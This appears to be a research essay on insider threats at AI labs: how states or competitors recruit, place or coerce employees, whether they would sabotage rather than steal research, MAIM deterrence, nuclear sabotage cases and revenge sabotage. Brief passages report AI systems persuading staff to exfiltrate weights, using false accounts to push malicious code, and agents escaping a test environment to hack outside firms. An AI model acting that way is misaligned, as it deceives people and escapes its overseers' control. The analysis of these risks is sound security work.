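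Reports of romantic approaches are also mostly anecdotal. TechSpot's *Seduction is the new spyware* (2025), which summarises an article in *The Times* of London, quotes James Mulvenon of Pamir Consulting. He says he receives many sophisticated LinkedIn requests from young Chinese women, and that two Chinese women tried to enter a Pamir conference uninvited. A former counterintelligence officer describes a Russian operative who married an American aerospace employee and had a long-term intelligence mission. The marriage would be serious evidence if the officer had given verifiable details. The LinkedIn requests are weak evidence because ordinary fraudsters send similar ones. Neither account concerns an AI lab.

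A recruiter can also disguise an approach as business. Burkett says that case officers often pose as successful businesspeople who can hire consultants and pay them well. This cover would suit AI, where investors and companies legitimately pay experts to explain the technology. A researcher might agree to talk for an hour about published work, and the client could gradually move on to the lab's unpublished work. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer whose Chinese contact claimed to work for a think tank, was convicted of espionage by a jury in 2018. No comparable case involving a researcher at a leading AI lab has become public.

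Investors can get information more openly. According to TechSpot, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center has warned start-ups about international pitch competitions with Chinese backers, because the organisers often require contestants to share intellectual property and personal details. The personal details could help the organisers spot and assess recruits, even if they never invested. Mulvenon adds that a foreign venture capitalist who buys a stake in a start-up can gain access to its early research. Some of this activity is legal, which makes it hard for a founder to tell an investor from an intelligence collector.

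Job offers from an AI venture in the employee's home country have the best support in actual AI cases, since they appear in the accounts of both Ding and Alfozan, but it is unclear what the offers led to. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) says that Ding began stealing shortly after a Chinese start-up offered him a senior post, but according to the dates in the indictment, he was already copying files before the emails about the offer. Such an offer gives an employee a reason to bring something valuable home, but much less reason to sabotage the old employer unless the new venture competes with it directly.

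Labs may hear about only a minority of these approaches. In an experiment for *Economic Espionage*, researchers at MITRE, an American non-profit that works for the government, sent employees three increasingly explicit messages from a supposed recruiter, based on real ones from foreign adversaries. Employees reported no more than 39% of incidents. If a lab's staff behaved similarly, four reports would suggest at least ten approaches. Employees who stayed silent hadn't necessarily accepted the offer, and many may have taken the messages for spam.

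### Placing someone in the job

A placed insider has to get hired, and remote work has made that easier. US prosecutors have brought a series of cases over North Koreans who take remote technology jobs at American companies under false or stolen identities. In one scheme, Christina Chapman of Arizona kept the companies' laptops running in her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. The workers got jobs at 309 American businesses, and the scheme brought in more than $17 million. A court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025.

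In July 2024 KnowBe4, a security-training company, disclosed that it had hired one of these workers, a North Korean, as a software engineer for its internal AI team. He had passed four video interviews, and a background check found nothing wrong because he was using the stolen identity of a real American. KnowBe4 noticed him when malware began to load on the laptop it had sent.

The North Korean workers mainly earn wages for their government, although some have stolen data or demanded money from their employers. The schemes are strong evidence that a state can place many people in technology companies, but much weaker evidence that it would do so to damage research. They also would not work as well at a leading AI lab, because a senior researcher usually has publications and is known to former supervisors and colleagues, and often works in an office. An impostor would have a better chance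 as a remote contractor who maintains software or prepares data.

A state could send someone whose name and qualifications are genuine, so that identity checks would not expose them. Kim Philby joined British intelligence under his own name after years of serving the Soviet Union, and his superiors promoted him repeatedly and considered him as a future head of the service. This method takes patience and a capable recruit, but it might produce an insider with far more influence than a contractor, since a good researcher who stays for several years will end up choosing experiments and reviewing other people's work.

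Axios lists international spies who pose as employees among the threats to AI developers, but names no example, and no case at a leading lab has become public. The labs have nevertheless hired thousands of people very quickly. Aviv Nahum of Above Security told the Journal that employers traditionally check who someone is and then trust what they do, which can miss a threat that develops later. His company sells monitoring software, so he has a commercial interest in the criticism, but his point about the limits of identity checks is fair. It also applies to employees whom outsiders recruit after they start work.

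### Coercion

Coercion has the least evidence of these methods in AI research. An outsider might restrict an employee's travel, threaten their relatives, invoke a legal duty, call in a debt, use blackmail or exploit an insecure visa. Only travel restrictions are well documented among people who work on AI, and most of those affected work for Chinese companies.

Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported in September 2026 that the Chinese government requires the spouses, children and other direct relatives of some AI and chip executives to seek approval before going abroad, even for a short trip. Earlier in the year, the government had restricted travel by leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Separate rules on exit bans, which stop a person from leaving the country, took effect on September 15. They cover cases ranging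 from criminal investigations to possible breaches of industrial and technological security. Bloomberg's sources did not know whether the family restrictions would apply to the relatives of everyone whose travel the government already controlled.

The government's stated or apparent aim in these measures is to keep knowledge in China, not to send saboteurs abroad. But they show that officials track particular researchers' families and can decide whether those families travel. An official with such powers could offer a researcher in California a parent's exit permit in return for a favour. This is an inference from what the system makes possible, and no public case shows an official using it this way against an employee of a foreign AI lab.

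China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. A Chinese court can't easily punish someone who stays in the United States and refuses, so the law would matter most to people who have family or property in China or hope to return. Commentators nonetheless often cite it as though it made every Chinese citizen abroad a potential agent. Axios also warns about authoritarian governments pressuring employees from their countries to spy, but it doesn't identify a case at an AI company.

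Blackmail is an old method, and Burkett describes Soviet sexual entrapment during the Cold War. Watt thinks that people who target AI companies may look for personal secrets to blackmail employees with, as well as technical information. Debt can make an employee easier to bribe, as it did with Ames, but it becomes coercion only when someone, such as a lender with links to an intelligence service, threatens the debtor. No public case involves an AI researcher coerced by blackmail or threats over debt.

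Dependence on a visa can make an employee easier to coerce. Foreign specialists in the United States often hold visas tied to their employer, and those who lose their jobs may have only about 60 days to find another sponsor or leave. An outsider who knows something that could get such an employee dismissed can therefore threaten her ability to stay in the country as well as her salary. She may also be afraid to ask for help. If a foreign official threatens her parents, she may not tell the lab for fear that her managers will regard her as a risk and dismiss her. This is an inference, but it suggests that a company that wants employees to report threats would need to reassure them about their jobs and immigration status.

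Burkett doubts that coercion produces good agents. People forced into spying are often angry and do just enough to avoid punishment, and CIA training actively discourages the method. He acknowledges that American law enforcement agencies regularly coerce informants by offering them a choice between cooperation and jail. Sabotage may be more like informing than long-term espionage, because a frightened employee who does the minimum could still do damage with a single act. But she could confess the next day, and her employer might then be able to repair the damage, so a careful state would probably prefer a willing insider if it could find one.

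### Could an AI do the recruiting?

Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, consider whether an AI system might persuade people at a lab to act against the lab's interests. In one of their scenarios, an AI persuades a lead security engineer to help copy the model weights out of the company. No such incident is publicly known. Eight experts they surveyed disagreed strongly about which of five scenarios was the most dangerous. In a related real event in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model used false accounts during a test to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. People noticed and stopped the attempt.

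Human recruiters could also use AI. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), by SCSP, an American think tank on technology and national security, considers how persuasive chatbots and artificial personas might change the recruitment cycle. The early stages seem easiest to automate because they involve researching many people and keeping up friendly correspondence with them.

### How common is recruitment?

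The best numbers on recruited and volunteer spies come from a database that the Pentagon's personnel security researchers have kept for decades. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) uses it to study 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences from 1947 onwards. Of the 67 who began after 1989, 60% volunteered and 40% were recruited. Volunteers most often started by contacting a foreign embassy.

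Foreign intelligence services brought in 60% of the recruits, and family or friends brought in the other 40%. Multiplying that 60% by the share of spies who were recruited gives about 24% of the recent group, or roughly 16 people, recruited directly by a foreign service. The recruitment cycle therefore describes how perhaps a quarter of these spies started. A lab that trained its staff only to spot approaches by strangers would prepare them for a minority of cases.

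Money was a motive for 28% of the recent offenders, down from 41% of those who began before 1980 and 45% of those who began in the 1980s. Divided loyalties, where someone feels attached to another country, came second at 22%. Disgruntlement and ingratiation, the wish to please somebody, followed at similar rates. Coercion was not among the leading motives. Sixty-eight percent of the recent offenders received no payment, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that foreign governments mainly buy their spies. However, some may have expected money and been caught before they received any.

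These percentages depend on how researchers code a person's motives. Burkett cites Herbig's earlier study, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), as finding that 47% of spies in the first period said they spied for money, rising to 74% in the 1980s. Herbig's later figures for the same periods are much lower, so the two reports probably measure different things. The broad finding that money mattered less after the Cold War is more reliable than any single percentage.

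Recruitment appears to be less common in cases other than espionage. Outsiders recruited or induced 157 of the insiders in Carnegie Mellon's database, or 14.0% of its malicious cases. Competitors recruited or induced only 29. The database also includes 238 insiders (21.3%) who colluded with someone outside, so at least 81 must have worked with an outsider who had not recruited or induced them. The database covers fraud as well as sabotage and theft, and an employee can commit fraud alone, whereas espionage usually needs someone to receive the information. That difference alone could account for much of the gap between 14% and Herbig's 40%.

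Neither database measures the risk at an AI lab. Both include only people whose cases became public, and an insider recruited and trained by a skilled intelligence service is probably harder to catch than one who volunteered by calling an embassy. The databases may therefore undercount recruited insiders. Herbig's subjects were all Americans, and many had security clearances, whereas AI labs employ many foreign nationals and generally do not require clearances.

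A government clerk might take serious risks for $50,000, but the same sum would mean little to an engineer with Alfozan's salary and shares. Small bribes should therefore be less effective at AI labs, and loyalty, friendship and ambition should matter relatively more. A recruiter could still exploit pay if an employee's shares collapsed in value, or by offering a senior role in a new national AI company.

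The finding that transfers best to AI research is that many insiders approach the outside party themselves. Volunteering doesn't depend on having a security clearance, and an AI employee with something valuable to offer could easily find interested governments or competitors. Studying volunteers also requires looking at their lives inside the organisation, because no outsider has yet contacted them when they first consider betrayal.

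### Does nationality predict risk?

Several officials in the Trump administration have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a national-security vulnerability, according to Mint. The concern is plausible, since a government has more ways to reach its own citizens than to reach foreigners, and divided loyalties are a common motive for espionage. But it is hard to say whether nationality identifies dangerous employees well enough to be useful.

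In Herbig's earlier study, 65% of American spies were born in the United States, according to Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists. The remaining 35% is well above the foreign-born share of the American population at the time, which was roughly one in eight. The figures suggest that birth abroad, or the family ties that often go with it, raised the average risk somewhat, though a better comparison would use the foreign-born share of people with access to secrets. Part of the difference may also come from where investigators looked.

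Even if employees from a particular country posed a higher average risk, nationality would be a poor test of individuals. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, of whom 400 come from a country it worries about. Each of those 400 has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a harmful insider, ten times the chance for everyone else. The lab should then expect 0.4 harmful insiders among the 400 and 0.16 among the other 1,600. If it treated all 400 as suspects, it would be wrong about roughly 99.9% of them and would still miss nearly three in ten of the expected insiders. These numbers are invented, but the result would be similar for any rare offence.

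The US government tried focusing on one country with the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that began in November 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage and trade secret theft. Its successes included the 2021 conviction of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had targeted aviation companies. The department's China-related cases in those years also went well beyond spying. A Cato Institute study of espionage and immigration cites announcements about the theft of General Electric's trade secrets, foreign bribery at a multi-level marketing company and the sale of counterfeit computer parts.

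The programme's prosecutions of academics particularly damaged its reputation. In many of these cases, prosecutors accused researchers of failing to disclose Chinese positions or funding but did not allege that they had passed secrets to anyone. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021 after a jury failed to agree. In January 2022, prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The department ended the initiative the following month. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said he had found no sign of bias in the prosecutions, but that grouping the cases by country had created a harmful perception of unequal treatment.

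This record shows how a search based on nationality can move from espionage to disputes about paperwork. It doesn't measure how often Chinese nationals betray their employers, because prosecutors were deliberately looking for cases connected with China. Cato cites a *Science* report that 54 scientists had lost their jobs by June 2020 after a separate inquiry into foreign ties by the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research.

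*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) calls for personnel vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities. Vetting could consider specific circumstances, such as an undisclosed payment or a threat to a relative, without treating nationality as evidence of disloyalty. It would also depend on employees' cooperation. A lab urgently needs to know if security officials have visited a Chinese researcher's parents, but she is less likely to report the visit if she has seen colleagues lose their jobs over their foreign ties.

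## Would a state use an insider to spoil research rather than steal it?

A state with an insider at a rival's AI lab would usually gain more from stealing research than from spoiling it, because theft helps its own developers catch up, while sabotage only delays the rival. Sabotage makes more sense for a state that is already ahead, or for one that cannot use what it steals and fears that its rival is about to gain a decisive lead. There is no proven case of state-directed sabotage in AI, so the evidence consists of strategic arguments and older cases from nuclear programmes.

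### What each choice gains and risks

Suppose a country's best lab is twelve months behind a foreign rival. An insider who copies the rival's training methods might save the lab six months of research, halving the gap. An insider who secretly ruins one of the rival's training runs might delay the rival by two months, narrowing the gap to ten. These figures are invented, and a large enough disruption would narrow the gap more than theft. But theft also gives the country better technology to use in its economy and army, which sabotage does not.

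A thief is also easier to keep in place than a saboteur. Copying a file leaves the original where it was, so colleagues have no reason to look for a culprit. Ding copied Google's files for almost a year before the company noticed. Sabotage has to damage something, and engineers will investigate the damage even if they first suspect a bug. If they find the insider, the state loses her future reports as well as any further sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne add that a state caught attacking American companies would face diplomatic consequences and risk retaliation.

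The number of competitors also affects the choice. If three foreign labs are about equally advanced, an insider at one of them can steal something close to the state of the art, but spoiling that lab's work leaves the other two unaffected.

China, the country that American writers worry about most, might not want to slow American research. Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), suggests that Chinese leaders could choose to be a "fast follower". They would let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, steal the results, and rely on China to put them to better use. Sabotage would then damage the research that China hoped to copy. Mueller does not claim to know Chinese policy.

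The leading state would gain little by using an insider to steal from a weaker lab. Mueller notes that a state that had already developed highly advanced AI might attack its competitors' projects to preserve its advantage. A state that is very far behind may also lean towards sabotage, because it can make little use of stolen methods without the chips and engineers to apply them.

The closer a rival is to a decisive advance, the less time a state has to exploit stolen methods. But a country with enough chips could use stolen model weights almost immediately. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney judge that China could very likely steal a model under the security they saw at American labs, and could stay competitive that way even if its own industry fell behind. A commenter defending the opposing view replied that stealing weights is arguably sabotage too, because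 it removes the rival's relative advantage. If so, a lab that guarded its weights well but its training process poorly could push a desperate rival from theft towards sabotage.

A short delay is valuable only if the state can use the time, for example to finish its own model or negotiate an agreement. Until it can, a patient state could have an insider steal research and report on progress, and save sabotage for an emergency.

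### Do states want to sabotage AI yet?

Banerjee and Aarne think that states are unlikely to sabotage AI models at current levels of capability, because they see no urgent race between the United States and China to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a broad range of important tasks at least as well as people), and because AI is not yet instrumental to developing weapons. States have historically aimed sabotage at military technology or critical infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne cite Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, and Triton, which targeted industrial control systems. They expect states to start sabotaging AI once it becomes central to weapons and weapons development and as strategically important as critical infrastructure, which they find plausible in the near future.

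Banerjee and Aarne's doubt applies only to attacks that make a model less capable. They still consider states the most likely attackers of AI integrity overall. A backdoor could give a state lasting influence over the people who use a model, which it would not get by making the model slightly worse. They also leave aside bugs planted in training software to slow a lab down, though they call such attacks "quite plausible", especially in an intense arms race. An insider working for a state might well plant such bugs.

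It is hard to say how far their conditions have been met. They cite a rise in the potential value of US Defense Department AI contracts from $269 million in August 2022 to $4.3 billion a year later. This shows rapid adoption, but contracts for logistics and analysis do not make AI essential to weapons. Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than military purchases. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds that neither the United States nor China seems to be thinking in terms of preventive attack. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. He warns that both could change their minds if they saw a single clear threshold ahead.

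### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A state might also influence a rival by threatening sabotage without carrying it out. The best-known version of this idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that a state that alone possessed superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might invent weapons that could defeat even a nuclear power, and that its rivals could not rely on its promises to be peaceful. The state might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, and a state that expected this would hesitate to try. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the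 nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Insiders come near the bottom of one proposed ladder of escalation. On this ladder, a state starts with espionage to learn what to target. It then moves to covert sabotage, in which well-placed or blackmailed insiders tamper with weights, training data or chip factories while hackers degrade the training process. Next come open cyberattacks on power and cooling, and later, physical attacks on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar ladder and says mutual threats of sabotage could become the default if governments agree on nothing better.

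A secret insider is a poor basis for a threat, however. A threat deters only if the rival believes it, and a state that proved it had someone inside a lab would soon lose that person. Even if the rival suspected its own staff without proof, it could respond by tightening security as easily as by slowing its research.

#### Can a state tell when to act?

Most of the published criticism concerns what states can see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, points out that data centres and chips are visible but better algorithms are not. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it surprised senior American policymakers and many AI developers, partly because its clever design used so little computing power. A state may act too late because it missed such an advance, or attack for no reason because it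 mistook a large commercial cloud project for a race to superintelligence. Arnold also doubts that intelligence agencies could follow work spread across many labs, or react in time if progress came in bursts.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that most projections give rivals months or years to respond. They want states to watch for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research with no human involvement. They add that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without a doctrine of sabotage, and they recommend inspections and other verification to improve visibility. This is a fair defence of their policy, but it does not help a state that has to decide on poor information today.

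A state has more reason to use an insider for spying than for sabotage, because a researcher inside the lab is one of the few sources who could tell it that a rival's algorithms had improved. The state would lose that source if it ordered her to wreck a training run. Arnold observes that monitoring a rival differs little from stealing its secrets, so the same person could easily do both.

#### Who did it, and would they strike back?

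Nuclear deterrence works partly because the victim of an attack would know whom to punish. Wildeford and Delaney argue that attacks involving AI may be much harder to trace. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the editors argue that a victim cannot deter covert sabotage by threatening punishment if it doesn't know whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker, because the prospect of losing a project is a deterrent no matter who would destroy it.

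That answer works for the loss itself, but it fits badly with their argument that early, limited sabotage should also communicate a state's growing alarm and willingness to go further. A training run that an insider has quietly spoiled looks like an ordinary failure, so the victim receives no message. If the state makes its responsibility clear enough to send one, it loses the deniability that made an insider attractive.

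Critics also fear escalation. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 US nuclear posture review as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, which might make China unwilling to attempt one. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misjudgement could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that this danger comes from the race itself, and that agreed steps and clear communication would reduce it. A spoiled experiment is far less likely to start a war than a missile strike on a data centre, but its smaller effect makes it a weaker deterrent.

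Rehman and colleagues also question whether the threat would stop anyone, since a state would lose about as much by giving up a project voluntarily as by having it attacked. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis makes a similar objection in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state would have to spend money on protection, and might choose less alarming methods of research. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume, questions the scheme's premise. He expects well-protected nuclear forces to survive the arrival of AGI, which would give a lagging nuclear power less reason to take extreme measures.

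RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) have since proposed in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States discourage attacks by making its AI industry more resilient. If a lab can quickly recover from a spoiled training run, a foreign state has less reason to risk an insider to spoil it. Hendrycks and his co-authors would be wary of taking this too far, because their theory requires projects to remain vulnerable.

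### Three cases from nuclear programmes

States have used people with trusted access to disrupt nuclear work. Three cases show what these people achieved, though the historical record is incomplete, especially for the two later ones.

Jomar Brun was a senior engineer at Vemork, the Norwegian plant that made heavy water, and had helped design its production process. After Germany occupied Norway in 1940, German scientists wanted the heavy water for nuclear research. Brun, who was in contact with the resistance and London, secretly contaminated the equipment with castor oil, which made the liquid foam and interrupted production. The interruptions were temporary, and no reliable figure exists for the total delay. In the autumn of 1942 the British called him to London, where his knowledge of the plant helped them plan the commando raid of February 1943. The raid destroyed the main heavy-water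 cells, but the Germans restarted production within months. Historians still argue about how much the sabotage and the raid mattered, since Germany was a long way from building a bomb.

The Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers, had access as suppliers. Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco worked with the network that the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan used to sell nuclear technology, and in Malaysia Urs oversaw the manufacture of centrifuge parts for Libya. The *New York Times* reported in 2008 that the CIA had paid the family as much as $10 million for information and for help in getting flawed equipment to Khan's customers. Inspectors had found vacuum pumps in Libya and Iran that looked sound but did not work properly. It is still unclear which faulty parts the Tinners altered or passed on, partly because the Swiss government destroyed many of the case files.

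Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the delay these parts caused. Information from inside the network had a clearer effect, since it helped Western governments intercept a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya in October 2003. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December. Swiss authorities later prosecuted the three men, who admitted export offences in 2012 under a deal that spared them further prison time.

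Reports about Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, disagree about who the insider was. In 2019 Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News that the Dutch intelligence service had recruited an Iranian engineer at the request of the CIA and Mossad. They said he posed as a mechanic, visited the plant several times in 2007, collected details of its systems and helped introduce the Stuxnet malware. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* instead identified the insider as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who died in a motorcycle accident in 2009, and said he had brought in the malware with a water pump. Ralph Langner, a security specialist who analysed Stuxnet, rejected the claim about the pump. No government has confirmed either account.

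The insider's effect is just as uncertain. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. But that damage came from later versions, which seem to have reached Natanz through Iranian contractors whose systems had been infected. American officials reportedly claimed that the wider operation delayed Iran by 18 months to two years, while sceptics pointed out that Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising. The covert phase ended in 2010, after the malware spread to other computers and a security company in Belarus discovered it.

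Historians cannot attribute a large, measured delay to the insider's own sabotage in any of these cases. Brun and the Tinners probably did more damage through what they told their sponsors than through sabotage, and the Natanz engineer may also have contributed most through his reports on the plant. But successful sabotage can stay secret, so the public record may leave out the best examples.

### How AI research differs

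The sponsoring states in these cases had little need to copy the work they attacked. The United States already had nuclear weapons when it targeted Khan's customers, and Britain mainly wanted to keep heavy water from an enemy. But a Chinese lab could learn a great deal from a leading American one, so the nuclear cases are weak evidence of whether China would choose sabotage over theft.

Lost work is also easier to replace in AI. Iran had to build new centrifuges, whereas a lab can restart a damaged training run from a checkpoint if it finds the fault in time. A subtle fault may do more harm, because the lab could train for weeks before noticing it and then have to decide which of its results to trust. A delay of weeks is short for a nuclear programme, but it could matter in AI if two developers were close to the same breakthrough.

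Germany had no comparable alternative to Vemork, whereas Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models. To slow American AI development, a foreign state would need insiders at several of these labs, and each one would increase the risk of exposure. Sabotaging one lab would be more worthwhile if that lab pulled far ahead of the rest, or if a government concentrated its effort in a single national project.

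The nuclear cases more closely resemble an American-recruited insider sabotaging a Chinese lab than a Chinese-recruited insider sabotaging an American one, because a country that believes it leads has less to steal and more to gain from delaying its rival. But Arnold thinks Chinese labs are probably much harder to infiltrate, and American agencies might well prefer to use anyone they did get inside to find out how far China had progressed.

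## Can grievance or conviction turn an employee into a saboteur?

An employee can decide to sabotage research without any outsider's involvement. Grievance is the better-documented motive. Researchers have studied dozens of people who damaged an employer's computer systems, and most of them wanted revenge. Conviction is harder to assess because, although many people at AI companies worry openly about what they are building, none is publicly known to have sabotaged the work for that reason.

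### Sabotage for revenge

The main evidence comes from CERT, a computer-security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, which worked with the US Secret Service. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which current or former staff used computers to sabotage an American organisation or harm someone. Nearly two thirds of the organisations were in information and telecommunications. The researchers read court records and investigators' reports, interviewed people at 25 companies, and traced each case back from the damage to when the insider first had the idea.

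In one case, a system administrator at a defence manufacturer had built the company's network alone and grew angry as his role shrank. The company dismissed him for abusing his colleagues. By then he had obtained the only backup of its manufacturing software and left behind a program that deleted the original. The company put its loss at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

Of the 49 insiders, 85% held a grievance before they acted, and nearly all of these concerned work. An event or series of events set off 92% of the attacks, most often the loss of a job, a dispute with the employer, or a demotion or transfer. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of cases. Four in five insiders had already worried somebody, for instance by arriving late, arguing with colleagues or doing poor work, and in 31% of cases another person knew something of what the insider was planning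 or doing. By the time of the attack, 59% of the insiders no longer worked for the organisation.

The study left out insiders who mainly wanted money or information, which partly explains why revenge was so common among its cases. This exclusion probably also explains much of the contrast with Carnegie Mellon's broader database, in which few insiders showed signs of disgruntlement. Keeney and colleagues found their cases through news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, and they warn that the sample may not represent incidents that employers kept quiet.

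Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, looked for a common pattern in the 30 cases with enough information. All 30 insiders had expected something from their employer that they did not get, such as a promotion, a bonus or the freedom to use the company's systems as they liked. Sometimes a reprimand or demotion meant to correct an employee's behaviour became another grievance.

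In this smaller group, 97% of the insiders had caused concern beforehand, compared with 80% in the full set. The choice of cases may account for the difference, because a file is likely to be fuller if colleagues had complained about the person for months. The 30 cases are also a subset of the original 49, so they don't confirm the earlier findings independently. Moore and colleagues say their comparisons can't be generalised with any confidence.

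### The critical path

Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, describe how a troubled employee becomes dangerous. Their "critical path" begins with predispositions, such as a psychiatric disorder that affects judgement, trouble getting along with people, a record of breaking rules, or ties to an organisation's adversaries. Stress at work, at home or over money then makes these problems worse. The employee starts to behave in ways that colleagues notice, perhaps quarrelling or ignoring security rules. Finally, the employer ignores the problem or handles it badly, and the employee attacks.

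Very few employees have all of these factors, and a sensible response from the employer can still take someone off the path, while a clumsy one can push them further along it. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose company fired him for monitoring executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company, and after he was caught he said he did it because security staff had treated him in a rude and humiliating way. He had an obvious interest in blaming someone else, but an employer's own conduct is the one part of the path it directly controls.

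Shaw and Sellers also write that dismissed employees committed more than 80% of the sabotage of critical infrastructure systems, but this figure looks wrong. In the 2005 study by Keeney and colleagues, 59% of the saboteurs were former staff, and employers had fired about half of those, or roughly 28% of all the saboteurs. A lab that believed the higher figure might put most of its effort into closing the accounts of people it dismisses, although 41% of the saboteurs in the study still worked for the organisation they attacked.

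Shaw and Sellers also state flatly that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts." They present no comparison with ordinary employees that could establish this, and the claim becomes circular if the act itself counts as evidence of poor adjustment. The claim is especially unreliable for people who act on principle, some of whom may be sociable, punctual and good at their jobs.

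#### The problem of hindsight

These studies include only people who had already acted. They leave out employees who missed a promotion, quarrelled with a manager and then did nothing, and there must be many of them. Once investigators know someone is a saboteur, they can nearly always find something in the person's past that looks like a warning. Shaw and Sellers acknowledge this, and say that the ability to predict who will commit a harmful act is "not well established".

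Suppose that 80% of saboteurs worry their colleagues in some way before they act, and that 20% of other employees do too. In a lab of 3,000 people with one saboteur, about 600 harmless employees would show this warning sign, so an employee who showed it would have roughly a one in 750 chance of being the saboteur. The 20% is invented because the studies did not measure it, and without that number the 80% is of very little use in judging any individual.

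The samples also leave out saboteurs whom nobody caught. They may have been calmer and given colleagues less reason to worry, in which case the published profile describes the saboteurs who are easiest to find.

### Which grievances fit an AI lab?

AI researchers may resent a manager who cancels their project after a year's work, gives a colleague the credit for their idea, or assigns the chips their experiment needs to another team. ByteDance blames its intern's alleged sabotage on a dispute over resources. Like many of a lab's staff, 86% of the people in the 2005 study held technical jobs, mostly as system administrators, programmers and engineers.

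The saboteurs in the CERT cases mostly used crude attacks. They deleted files, changed passwords and defaced websites, and most victims discovered the attack only when something visibly went wrong. Someone seeking revenge usually wants the employer to notice the damage, so quietly corrupting an experiment would be much less satisfying. The cases are therefore reasonable evidence that an aggrieved engineer might wreck a training run, but weak evidence that one would spend months falsifying results. Patient manipulation makes more sense for someone who wants to change what the lab does, and that person may have no personal complaint against it.

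### Open dissent at AI companies

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of companies building frontier AI models published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). They asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). By August 2, the letter had 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026).

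The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Some of the signatories of this letter run the companies, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, so "dissent" is not quite the right word for it. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes a statement in which OpenAI agreed that the world may at some point need to slow the advance of AI.

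Other protests have set staff more clearly against management. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation if they spoke about serious risks. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI, resigned that May and wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, had left a few weeks earlier because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly.

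Military work has provoked larger protests. Hendrix (2026), in *Google Employees Push Back on Government Surveillance Contracts*, recounts that in 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen engineers resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. In 2026, after Anthropic rejected an arrangement with the US Department of War, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI urged their companies to keep limits on military AI. They accused officials of trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

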